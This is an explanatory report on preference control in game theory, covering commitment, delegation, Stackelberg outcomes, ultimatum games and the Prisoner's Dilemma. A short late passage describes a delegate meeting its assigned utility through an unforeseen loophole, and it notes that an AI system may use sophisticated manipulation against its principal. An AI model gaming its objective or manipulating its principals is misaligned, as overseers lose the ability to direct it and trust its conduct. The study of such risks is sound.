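# Influencing other agents through their preferences in games

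## Games, preferences and commitment

Preference control means influencing the outcome of a game by setting or changing what a player wants, then leaving that player to choose its own actions. The player may be oneself, an agent acting on one's behalf, or a rival. Economists and game theorists have written about the idea since about 1960, largely because changing what a player wants can make a threat or promise believable when words alone would not.

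Suppose a firm has a market to itself and a rival is considering entering. The firm's owner would like to threaten a price war, but once the rival has entered, a price war would cost the owner more than sharing the market, and the rival knows it. So the owner hires a manager who enjoys price wars, gives the manager control of prices, and lets the rival find out. The rival now expects a price war if it enters, so it stays out and the owner keeps the monopoly.

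Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, used this entry problem to argue that when firms' profits depend on one another's decisions, the firm that aims to maximize profit does not always earn the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner earns 10 as a monopolist, 4 from sharing the market and 1 from a price war, while the rival earns 3 from sharing, loses 2 in a price war and gets 0 by staying out. The owner would respond to entry by sharing, which earns 4 rather than 1, so the rival enters. Now suppose the owner delegates the decision to a manager who cares about the firm's profit but also gets satisfaction worth 5 from fighting. Fighting is worth 6 to the manager and sharing only 4, so the manager would fight. The rival then stays out to avoid losing 2, and the owner earns 10 instead of 4.

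The owner here is a principal, the party whose interests are at stake, and the manager is a delegate, the agent that plays on the principal's behalf. The owner's profit is the owner's true payoff, which is what an outcome is worth to a player by the standard that player started with. The manager's taste for fighting is part of the function that guides the manager's choice, which this literature treats as separate from true payoff. This report calls that function assigned utility when someone has set or altered it.

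### Players, actions and payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a utility function for each. The players' chosen actions together determine an outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, an outcome can be a sum of money, having won, or a feeling of guilt, and only the players' evaluation of it matters to the theory. A player's utility function represents that evaluation by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers.

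*Nash without Numbers* (2026) sets out the usual notation. There are n players. Player i has a finite set of actions Aᵢ, and A is the set of all combinations of one action per player. Player i's utility function uᵢ assigns a real number to each combination in A. Players may randomise, and a player's utility is then the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each combination.

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest utility available, given what the others do. A dominant action is a best response whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone. In symbols, the combination a is an equilibrium if uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action b, where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions.

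Two small games will serve as test cases throughout. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is dominant because it gives a player 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

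The Stag Hunt goes back to a remark of Rousseau's about hunters who must all keep to their posts if they are to catch a deer, while a hare runs past that any of them could catch alone. The payoffs are those of Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominant, because the best response to stag is stag and the best response to hare is hare. Both matching pairs are equilibria, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Skyrms observes that a player who thinks the other equally likely to do either will hunt hare, since stag then yields 2 on average and hare yields a certain 3. With these numbers, stag is worthwhile only when the chance that the other hunts stag exceeds three quarters. The obstacle in the Stag Hunt is a lack of trust, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma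 a player does better by defecting even if it is certain that the other will cooperate. Changing what a player wants therefore has quite different effects in the two games.

### Commitment

The owner in the opening case had a threat that nobody had reason to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic treatment of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Schelling's sense, a threat is a declaration that one will respond to some act in a way one would plainly prefer not to when the time came. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is only a warning, because the householder would want to call them anyway. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out only hurts the person who made it, so a rational listener who sees that the speaker can still back down will ignore it.

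The speaker needs a commitment, which is a binding step, taken before play, that limits or changes later choices and that others can take into account. Schelling's example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Saying "I will not go above sixteen" does little to persuade the seller. The buyer could make the statement true by moving the business that makes the location convenient, but the house would then be worth less to the buyer, who would gain nothing. The buyer could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000, so the seller could sell at $16,000 or not at all. In Schelling's words, the buyer's incentive has been "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly changed", and the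 buyer pays nothing for the change if the seller gives way.

A player in a game can gain by giving up options. An extra option is at worst useless to someone deciding alone, but in a game the other players act on their expectations, and if they know that a player can retreat, they have a reason to push. Schelling found this tactic in wage bargaining, where union officials who hope for $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 stir up their members until the officials could not accept less than $2 without losing their jobs. Insurance companies can also threaten to sue more credibly than the drivers they insure, because a company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

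Schelling also defined commitment precisely, as a player visibly and irreversibly lowering some of its own payoffs. In the game below, Column moves first and Row replies.

| | I | II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Without a penalty, Row will answer I with i and II with ii. Column foresees this and chooses I, which gives Column 5 rather than 2 and leaves Row with 2. Now suppose that, before Column moves, Row accepts a penalty of 5 for playing i. Row's payoffs in the top line drop to −3 and −4, and ii becomes dominant. Column can now get only 1 from I or 2 from II, so it chooses II, and Row gets 5. Row has only lowered its own payoffs, but its result rises from 2 to 5 because Column changes its choice and Row never incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 is enough. With a smaller one, Row would still answer I with i, Column would still choose I, and Row's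 payoff would fall by the amount of the penalty.

Commitments can also go wrong. If the seller has already sworn to take no less than $19,000 when the buyer's bet becomes known, their positions are incompatible and there is no sale. The seller may also pay the third party to cancel the bet. A commitment does not change what the other side does if they have not heard of it or have no evidence for it. Schelling therefore looked closely at who can send messages to whom, and at what a player can prove rather than merely assert.

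When one player commits first and the other responds, the result is called the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, the German economist who described markets with a leading firm and a follower in 1934. Suppose two firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If they choose quantities at the same time, each produces 4 in equilibrium and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it produces 6, the other's best response is 3, and the price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The commitment must be binding, because with the follower producing 3, the leader would earn more by cutting its own output to 4.5, and a follower that expected the cut would produce more than 3.

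A player can commit itself by changing its preferences. *The Strategy of Conflict* already discusses both rules that remove an option and penalties that make it unattractive. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) distinguishes more sharply between promises to restrict one's actions and commitments that a player makes by changing its preferences. There, the player sorts outcomes into broad categories and treats all payoffs within a category as equal. Lecouteux (2017), in *Micro-microfoundations*, gives an example closer to the market just described. One firm maximises its own profit minus some fraction of its rival's. The rival expects aggression and produces less, and with the right fraction the firms reach the Stackelberg outcome even though they choose at the same time. With the numbers above, the right fraction is 1, so the firm cares only about the difference between the two profits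 and will produce 6 whatever its rival does. It does not want to cut back to 4.5, because that would shrink its lead from 9 to 6.75.

### The preference game

These cases share the structure of a preference game, which has two stages. It builds on an ordinary game in which the players have utility functions u₁, …, uₙ.

1. In stage one, someone (call this party the chooser, c) selects an assigned utility v for one of the agents, agent i.
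2. In stage two, the players play the game with v in place of uᵢ, and arrive at a Nash equilibrium a\*(v).

The chooser then receives u_c(a\*(v)), its true payoff from the actions the players took. In stage one, it chooses v to maximize this payoff. The function v affects the payoff only by changing the players' behaviour. In the opening case, the owner does not share the manager's pleasure in fighting and would prefer that no fighting occur.

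Being able to choose the utility function cannot leave the chooser worse off if only one party chooses, it is free to leave the function unchanged, and each version of the game has a single equilibrium. At worst, the chooser sets v equal to uᵢ and gets the original result. That guarantee does not extend to cases where several players choose at once, as in Lecouteux's model. There, each player picks the weights that its utility function will give to its own material payoff and to everyone else's. Stage one is therefore itself a game, and it is in equilibrium when no player could raise its material payoff by picking different weights.

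The definition makes some strong assumptions. Other players must be able to observe v, and v must stay fixed once chosen. Lecouteux assumes that some mechanism, such as a contract, holds the chosen preferences in place. It must also be clear which equilibrium follows. Lecouteux assumes that there is only ever one, which he admits is a very strong assumption, though he argues that his main results do not need it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), which studies a leader who commits in front of several followers, assumes that followers who move simultaneously settle on whichever equilibrium is best for the leader. In the Stag Hunt, an assumption like that makes the difference between a payoff of 4 and a payoff of 3.

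Evolution can select preferences without anyone choosing them deliberately. In models of the evolution of preferences, which *Smart Transformations* (2015) summarises, each individual acts on a subjective utility function, but an objective payoff determines how well the individual reproduces. A preference that differs from the objective payoff can therefore spread if having it leads to a higher objective payoff.

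How much an agent can gain by changing preferences in a game depends heavily on whose preferences it can change. If Row can change only its own preferences, or those of a delegate playing in its place, it cannot gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection remains dominant for Column, so Row's true payoff can never exceed 1, and a taste for cooperation would lower it to 0. In the Stag Hunt, the same power is valuable. If Row comes to attach a bonus of more than 3 to hunting stag, stag becomes dominant for Row, Column's best response is to hunt stag too, and Row is certain to get a true payoff of 4. If Row can instead change Column's preferences in the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving Column a taste for cooperation worth more than 2 makes cooperation dominant for Column. Row then defects and gets 5, while Column gets 0 by its original preferences.

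Lecouteux illustrates a change in one's own preferences with the Greek debt talks of 2015. In his simplified version, Athens can accept austerity or refuse it, and Brussels can give aid or withhold it. Athens gets 3 if it refuses and still receives aid, 1 if it accepts austerity without aid, and 0 if it refuses without aid and defaults, so a threat to refuse whatever Brussels does is a bluff. But a government that values keeping its election promise for its own sake, enough to rank default above austerity, will refuse in either case. Brussels then gives aid, because it gets 1 from giving it and 0 from withholding it. Lecouteux reads the public statements of the finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, as a sincere attempt to play this second game. But Varoufakis's preferences did not bind the whole government, which accepted austerity after he had resigned and his position had lost out within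 it.

For delegates, Schelling supplied a worked example. The third number in each cell, in brackets, is what an outside party would receive.

| | I | II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 5, 3 (2) | 0, 2 (1) |
| **ii** | 0, 4 (1) | 1, 5 (0) |

Column again moves first. Row would answer II with ii, so Column chooses II and gets 5, while Row gets 1. If Row irrevocably hands its move to the outside party, that delegate will reply i in either case, because i gives it 2 rather than 1 after I, and 1 rather than 0 after II. Column's best choice is then I, and Row receives 5. Even if Row has to pay the delegate's reward of 2, it keeps 3, compared with the 1 it would get by playing for itself. Delegation helps Row because the delegate has different payoffs, and it doesn't require the delegate to be especially skilled or tough.

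Changing another player's utility function usually takes money. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players publicly promise payments before they act, and everyone's utility function is updated to include them. The true payoff of a player who makes a promise must then subtract what that player pays out. Schelling showed that such a promise can leave its recipient worse off. In one of his games, Row moves first, and without a promise Row settles for 1 while Column gets 10. A different opening move could bring Row 10, but Column would not make the reply Row needs. Row therefore promises Column 2 for making that reply, which gives Column a reason to make it and lets Row safely choose that opening. The result is 8 for Row and 3 for Column, so Column ends up 7 worse off even though Row only added to Column's payoffs.

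## How setting a preference differs from setting an action

Action control means influencing an outcome by fixing what an agent does, for example through a contract that sets how much a factory will produce. Someone who can give an agent any utility function they choose also has action control, because for every action there is a utility function that makes that action dominant. If the agent gets 1 from every outcome in which it takes the action and 0 from every other outcome, it will take the action no matter what the other players do.

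In *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado study players who each choose their own preferences before play. They show that every Nash equilibrium of the original game can still arise in equilibrium. Each player adopts a preference that makes its equilibrium action dominant, so no player can change its opponents' actions by switching to another preference. Since each player is already making its best response to those actions, it gains nothing by switching.

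Setting a preference is less like setting an action when the agent has to randomise, as a security force does when it varies its patrols. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) lists airports, ports and wildlife reserves among the places where defenders have used software to work out such random schedules. An agent's utility from a mixture of actions is an average of its utilities from those actions, so a mixture can be as good as the best action but never better. A utility function can make the agent willing to follow the schedule, but something else has to make it choose each action with the right probability.

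Setting an agent's action cannot achieve everything that setting its preferences can. A fixed action is the same in all circumstances, but the best action often depends on what another player has done or on a fact that only the agent knows.

### An ultimatum over 10 coins

In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a sum, say 10 coins, by offering a whole number of them to a responder. If the responder accepts, it gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest. If it rejects, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about coins will accept 1 coin rather than none, so the proposer has no reason to offer more than 1.

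Fixing the responder's action does not help it. If it must accept everything, the proposer offers 0, and if it must reject everything, there is never a deal. Suppose instead that the responder feels a penalty of 8.5 for accepting, and that the proposer knows this. Accepting k coins is worth k − 8.5 to the responder and rejecting is worth 0, so it accepts only 9 or 10. The proposer therefore offers 9, because it keeps 1 coin that way and would get nothing from any other offer.

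| Responder | Offers it accepts | Proposer's best offer | Coins for the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about coins | 1 to 10, and perhaps 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Must accept | All | 0 | 0 |
| Must reject | None | No offer helps | 0 |
| Feels a penalty of 8.5 for accepting | 9 and 10 | 9 | 9 |

The responder's assigned utility from the deal is 0.5, but its true payoff is 9 coins. Any penalty between 8 and 9 has the same effect. A penalty of 9.5 would be too large. The responder would then accept only 10 coins, and the proposer would have no reason to offer them because it would get nothing either way.

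The responder's new preference affects the outcome only by determining which offers the responder would reject. Winter and colleagues prove that, in the ultimatum game in general, how a player ranks two offers it would accept makes no difference. They also show that any division is possible if both players can choose their preferences, since the proposer can also become unwilling to give up more than a certain amount. The responder gets 9 coins here because only the responder can change its preference.

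In laboratory ultimatum games, many proposers offer a fair share, and responders regularly reject small positive offers. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) shows that a taste for punishing unfair offers can succeed in evolution when players interact in small groups. Players in the model then almost always split the sum equally, though not out of altruism.

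### Contingent plans

The responder would do just as well with a contingent plan, which lists a response to every situation the agent might face. A responder committed to rejecting offers of 0 to 8 and accepting 9 or 10 also gets 9 coins. With 11 possible offers there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, contingent plans, and the penalty of 8.5 leads the responder to follow one of them. The gain therefore comes from responding differently to different offers, and a preference is one way to make the responder do that.

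Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a smaller game in which only a conditional commitment helps. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, left is dominant for Column, Row answers with top, and each gets 2. Column gains nothing by committing to left, and if it commits to right, Row plays bottom and Column gets 1. But if Column commits to answer top with right and bottom with left, Row gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom and Column gets 3.

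Column could get the same result by changing its preferences so that it feels a penalty of more than 2 for playing left after top. Either way, Column has to see Row's move before choosing its own. If they moved at the same time, the new preference would leave no stable pair of actions, because Column would want to answer top with right, Row to answer right with bottom, Column to answer bottom with left, and Row to answer left with top again.

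When all players choose their preferences, conditional responses are the only source of new outcomes. Winter and colleagues prove that if each player's assigned utility depends only on its own action, the players can sustain nothing but the Nash equilibria of the original game. At any other outcome, some player could do better with a different action. It can adopt a preference for that action and keep the gain, since nobody else will react. (When only one player can commit, a fixed action may still pay, as it does for the Stackelberg leader.)

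Conditional preferences can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players come to dislike, by a margin of more than 2, any outcome in which one cooperates and the other defects. Each then wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Neither has a reason to go back to its old preferences, because it would then defect, the other would defect in reply, and its true payoff would fall from 3 to 1.

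Altruism does not work as well here. A player who adds a fraction of the other's payoff to its own needs a fraction of at least two thirds to cooperate with a cooperator, but a quarter is enough to make it cooperate with a defector. A selfish player can therefore exploit any altruist who would sustain cooperation. Winter and colleagues find that, leaving aside cases of exact indifference, only preferences that reciprocate can sustain cooperation in games of this kind.

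They also work out which outcomes the players can sustain in any two-player game when both can choose any preferences and neither randomises. These are exactly the outcomes that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can guarantee itself 1, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, choosing preferences achieves nothing, because neither player can get more than its guarantee without pushing the other below its own.

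### Information that only the agent has

A contingent plan can replace a preference only if someone can list the contingencies and tell which one has occurred. This is easy when there are 11 possible offers that everyone can see, but much harder when the right action depends on something only the agent knows.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally likely states of the world and two options. The first option pays 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the second does the reverse. A principal who cannot tell the states apart gets an average of 0 from either option. The agent has better evidence, so it thinks a is 80% likely when the state is a, and b is 90% likely when the state is b. If it shares the principal's goal, it picks the right option in both states and the principal always gets 1.

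The two states look the same to other people, so no plan based on what they can see would do this. A plan to take the first option in state a would need someone to check the state, because otherwise the agent could claim whichever state suited it. An agent with the right goal has no reason to lie about the state.

Setting an agent's preference can be worthwhile even if the goal is not exactly right. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) uses a standard model in which the principal and agent both prefer a higher action when the state is higher, but the agent always wants a somewhat higher action than the principal. Suppose the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The principal wants the action to equal the state, and its loss is the square of the difference, while the agent wants the state plus 0.2. The best fixed action, 0.5, gives the principal an average loss of about 0.083.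 An agent free to choose any action is always off by 0.2, so the loss is 0.04. If the principal lets the agent choose any action up to 0.8, the average loss drops to about 0.029.

The best arrangement here combines the agent's preferences with a limit on its actions. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) credits the basic theory to the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that a principal should give an agent more discretion the closer their preferences are. In the example, the cap should be 0.9 for an agent that wanted only 0.1 too much.

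How much misalignment a principal can tolerate depends on how much it delegates. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values almost perfectly match its own, and the agent's beliefs almost perfectly match what the principal would believe after learning them. For a particular kind of decision, a well-informed agent can be worth using even if its values differ noticeably from the principal's.

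A similar trade-off arises between giving a machine orders and giving it a goal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that tries to infer and pursue the person's preferences can always do better than one that obeys literally. The paper also finds that this advantage can shrink when the robot has a wrong model of what the person cares about or how rational the person is.

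### Where a goal is weaker than an instruction

A goal can leave the outcome undecided. Suppose that the two hunters in the Stag Hunt stop caring about their own catch and care only about the joint total. Both now have the same utility function:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 8 | 3 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 6 |

If one hunter expects the other to hunt hare, hunting hare gives a total of 6 and hunting stag only 3. So it is still an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, even though they would each prefer the total of 8 from hunting stag together. The new goal makes cooperation easier, because hunting stag is now worthwhile when the chance that the other hunter will do so exceeds three eighths, down from three quarters. Hunters who have no idea what to expect will therefore hunt stag. But two hunters who have always hunted hare still have no reason to change, whereas someone who could fix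 both actions would have them both hunt stag.

*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* has a related result for players whose only choice of preferences is which of their payoffs to group together and treat as equal. When the players' interests coincide completely, the outcomes they can sustain are the Nash equilibria of the original game, including the inefficient ones. The sustainable outcomes are all efficient only under a stricter definition of equilibrium, which requires that no change of grouping could lead to a better outcome.

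Anyone who sets preferences therefore has to decide how to judge a change that allows several results. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes two measures, which are the best and worst results for the principal among the equilibria that might follow. For the hunters' shared goal, these are 8 and 6. In the incentive problems that Novikov surveys, arbitrarily small bonuses close such a gap, but the Stag Hunt needs a bonus of more than 3 for hunting stag, or a promised payment of that size.

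Fixing an action largely avoids this problem in a two-player game. Conitzer points out that once one player has committed to a strategy, the other only has to choose a best response, so neither has to guess which equilibrium they will play.

The preferences a designer can set may also be limited. In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns to maximise the total. The function is "Markov" if each number depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward function can capture.

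Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each, and its designer will accept two lefts or two rights but not one of each. If the reward depends only on the room and the turn, the scores for left-left and right-right have the same total as the scores for left-right and right-left, so the two acceptable routes cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. Letting the reward also depend on a record of the first turn solves the problem.

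*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another case, where two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. The agent collects the same rewards under both, so no Markov reward function can rank one above the other. A successful threat has the same structure, because the agent never has to carry it out. A designer can still reward carrying out the threat, so that the agent would want to do so if the threat failed.

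Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when they have only a narrow range of preferences to choose from. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is enough that they can choose to treat different payoffs as equal. If they treat the 3 from mutual cooperation and the 5 from defecting against a cooperator as equal, they gain nothing by defecting against a cooperator. They still defect against a defector, because they prefer 1 to 0.

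An agent may also satisfy its assigned utility in a way that nobody foresaw. Suppose the responder with the 8.5 penalty is a delegate that incurs the penalty only when it says yes in person. If it can get a colleague to say yes, it avoids the penalty, and a proposer who realises this will offer 1 coin. More capable agents have more such options. Herrmann and colleagues note that an AI system may have methods that its principal lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may face situations that the principal never would have. An agent with only one permitted action cannot make such discoveries, whether harmful or useful.

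### Committing to a set of actions

A player can also rule out some of its actions and leave the rest open. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) mentions a general who burns a bridge behind the troops and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies such games in general, where players first commit to a subset of their strategies and then choose from that subset.

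Ruling out an action has the same effect as giving it a utility so low that the player would never choose it. Someone with unlimited control over a player's preferences can therefore rule out actions, but someone who can only rule out actions cannot always achieve what setting preferences can. In the ultimatum game, ruling out either accepting or rejecting gets the responder no more than 0. The penalty of 8.5 works because a large enough offer can outweigh it.

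Bade and colleagues consider two players who restrict their own actions at the same time. Each player chooses from a continuous range of actions and has a single best response to whatever the other does. The players can reach a new outcome only if at least one of them is making its best response in the original game. To test whether they can reach it, it is enough to check "simple" commitments, in which one player fixes a single action and the other makes its best response to that action the upper or lower limit of its range.

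For example, in the market from the previous section, where the price is 12 minus total output, suppose firm A commits to producing 5 and firm B rules out producing less than 3.5, its best response to 5. As leader, A would normally produce 6, but B can no longer cut back to 3, so producing 6 would lower A's profit from 17.5 to 15. A therefore stays at 5, and B earns 12.25, compared with 9 when A leads and B has made no commitment.

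Both firms would earn 18 if each produced 3, but neither would be playing its best response, so they cannot reach this outcome by ruling out actions. Bade and colleagues show that outcomes reached by ruling out actions are almost always inefficient, and that committing in several small steps does not help. The original Nash equilibria also remain possible. But the published version, *Bilateral commitment*, adds that in some games these restrictions lead to outcomes better for both players than any of the original equilibria.

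If the firms could choose any preferences, they could sustain the outcome in which each produces 3. Each would have to want to produce 3 if the other does, and 12 otherwise. Neither could then profit from adopting a different preference, because the other firm would produce 12 and the price would be zero at best.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the same limitation. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional restriction brings about cooperation in this game, but a commitment to cooperate if the other player commits to the same can make cooperation stable. Renou finds, however, that letting players rule out strategies can lead to efficient results when the game is repeated a fixed number of times. In *Sequential commitment games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017) let players commit voluntarily, one decision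 at a time. For two players who are never indifferent between outcomes, they find an order of commitments that always leads to a single, efficient result.

All of this assumes that players can choose their own restrictions and that others can see them. Conitzer studies a player whose opponent can tell only some of its actions apart. Row's payoff comes first:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
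| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

With no commitment, Row plays a, Column plays B, and Row gets 2. If Row can commit fully, it mixes a and b equally, which makes Column willing to play A, and Row gets 6.5 on average. If Column cannot tell a from b, or c from d, Row can no longer credibly promise to play b, because it would always prefer to switch to a and Column would not notice. Row's best option is then to mix a and d equally while Column mixes A and B equally. This gives Row 3.5, and Row has no reason to switch from d to c because both are worth the same to it.

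Limited commitment can be worse than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) describes a leading firm that must choose one of several sets of quantities before it competes with a follower. If the sets divide its whole range of quantities into intervals, the leader earns at least as much as in its worst equilibrium without commitment. With other sets, it may earn less. In one example, the leader must choose between producing more than 1/8 but at most 1/3, and producing an amount outside that range. Without commitment, each firm would produce about 0.45, and the leader would earn about 0.124.

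If the leader chooses to stay outside the range, the follower may expect it to produce 1/8, and will then produce about 0.73. The leader would prefer to produce about 0.23 in response, but it has ruled that out, and 1/8 is the best quantity left. The follower's expectation is therefore correct, and the leader earns only about 0.024. To avoid this, the leader chooses the range from 1/8 to 1/3, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. If it were free to make no commitment, it could be sure of 0.124.

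## Choosing the preferences of oneself or one's delegate

Being unable to lie convincingly can make a person worth trusting. Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that someone known to blush when lying can have a great advantage where trust matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor can hand money to a partner. If the partner deals honestly, each gains 2. If the partner steals, the partner gains 3 and the investor loses 1. A partner who cares only about money would steal, so the investor keeps the money and both get 0. A partner whose guilt at stealing is worth more than 1 would deal honestly, and if the investor can see this, both get 2.

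In Frank's model, tastes emerge because they solve commitment problems, in which people need to bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. These tastes differ greatly from those assumed in conventional models of rational choice. An observable sign of conscience, such as a blush, matters as much as the conscience itself, because a conscience that nobody could detect would not persuade an investor.

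### Changing one's own preferences

*Strategic Choice of Preferences* (Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people learn over their lifetimes which preferences serve them best in which games. It calls these preferences personas and suggests that moods and emotions are examples. A mood can serve as a commitment because people cannot easily drop it and their faces and voices tend to reveal it, but it wears off. The paper cites an experiment on the ultimatum game in which responders rejected low offers far more often when they had little time to decide.

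One of their games shows how a player can gain by ceasing to care about its own payoff. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Right is dominant for Column, so Row chooses up and each gets 1. If Column adopts the persona of a saint, who wants only what is best for Row, then Row can choose down, because Column will respond with left to give Row 3. Column's true payoff rises from 1 to 2, so Column would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff for the ability to ignore its own interests.

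Lecouteux gives a general test for such gains in *Choosing one's preferences*. Players make such commitments whenever the game has a Stackelberg outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. If Column could move first in the game above, it would choose left, Row would choose down, and Column would get 2. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because Column would want to switch to right if Row plays down. If Column visibly prefers left, it no longer wants to switch, so it can get the leader's payoff without moving first.

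The Stag Hunt fails this test. A leader would hunt stag and the other hunter would follow, but both hunting stag is already an equilibrium, so a new preference can only help the hunters reach it.

Personas can include preferences that no utility function over outcomes can represent. In another of the games in Wolpert and colleagues, Column gains by acting at random:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
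| **Up** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Down** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

Column's dominant action is again right, so Row plays up and Column gets 1. If Row knows that Column will toss a coin to choose between left and right, Row expects 3 from up and 4.5 from down, so it plays down and Column gets 5.5 on average. If Column simply preferred left, Row would also play down, but Column would get only 5. Column has to value the randomness itself to toss the coin willingly.

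A player may even gain by wanting to minimise its own payoff, if the other player reacts favourably enough. In a game with four actions per player and contrived payoffs, Wolpert and colleagues let both players choose between maximising and minimising their own payoffs. Each player gets 1 if both maximise and 4 if both minimise. Minimising is also better against a maximiser, yielding 3 rather than 1.

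### Two changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A player who changes alone cannot gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other will defect anyway. The essay *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma* considers what happens if both players can change. Each comes to dislike being the lone defector, perhaps out of shame. With the payoffs used here, a penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator changes the game to this:

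| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and neither player has a reason to go back to its old preferences, because the other would respond by defecting. Adopting the penalty is also safe, because if the other player keeps its old preferences, a player with the penalty will still defect and get 1, as before.

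But mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time and gets a true payoff of 2.25 on average. The players have turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. Neither wants to exploit a cooperator any more, but each wants to cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

Altruism can have the same effect as shame, though only with certain payoffs. Wolpert and colleagues study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 4, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. A "charitable" player, who gives equal weight to both payoffs, cooperates with a cooperator because the average payoff is then 5 rather than 3, and defects against a defector because the average is then 4 rather than 3. A selfish player therefore cannot exploit a charitable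 one, and two charitable players can sustain cooperation.

This works because defecting gains a player much more against a defector (4 rather than 0) than against a cooperator (6 rather than 5). Wolpert and colleagues prove that some degree of charity can sustain cooperation only if the gain against a defector is larger. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has the opposite pattern, which is why altruism could not sustain cooperation in it.

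Fines can undermine this kind of cooperation. In the game with payoffs of 6, 5, 4 and 0, two charitable players who each give their own payoff a weight of 0.35 and the other's a weight of 0.65 can cooperate and get 5 each. Without a fine, a charitable player facing a selfish defector values defection at 4 and cooperation at 3.9, so it defects. If every defector is fined 0.5, those values become 3.5 and 3.575, so the charitable player cooperates and gets 0, while the selfish player gets 5.5. Being selfish is then the better choice whatever the other player is like, so both players become selfish and defect, and each gets 3.5 after the fine. Wolpert and colleagues offer this as an explanation of "crowding out", where an incentive to cooperate makes people cooperate less.

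*Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma* conjectures that nobody can gain at others' expense by changing their own values, because the others could always leave theirs unchanged. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but competition between firms is a counterexample.

### Managers in a duopoly

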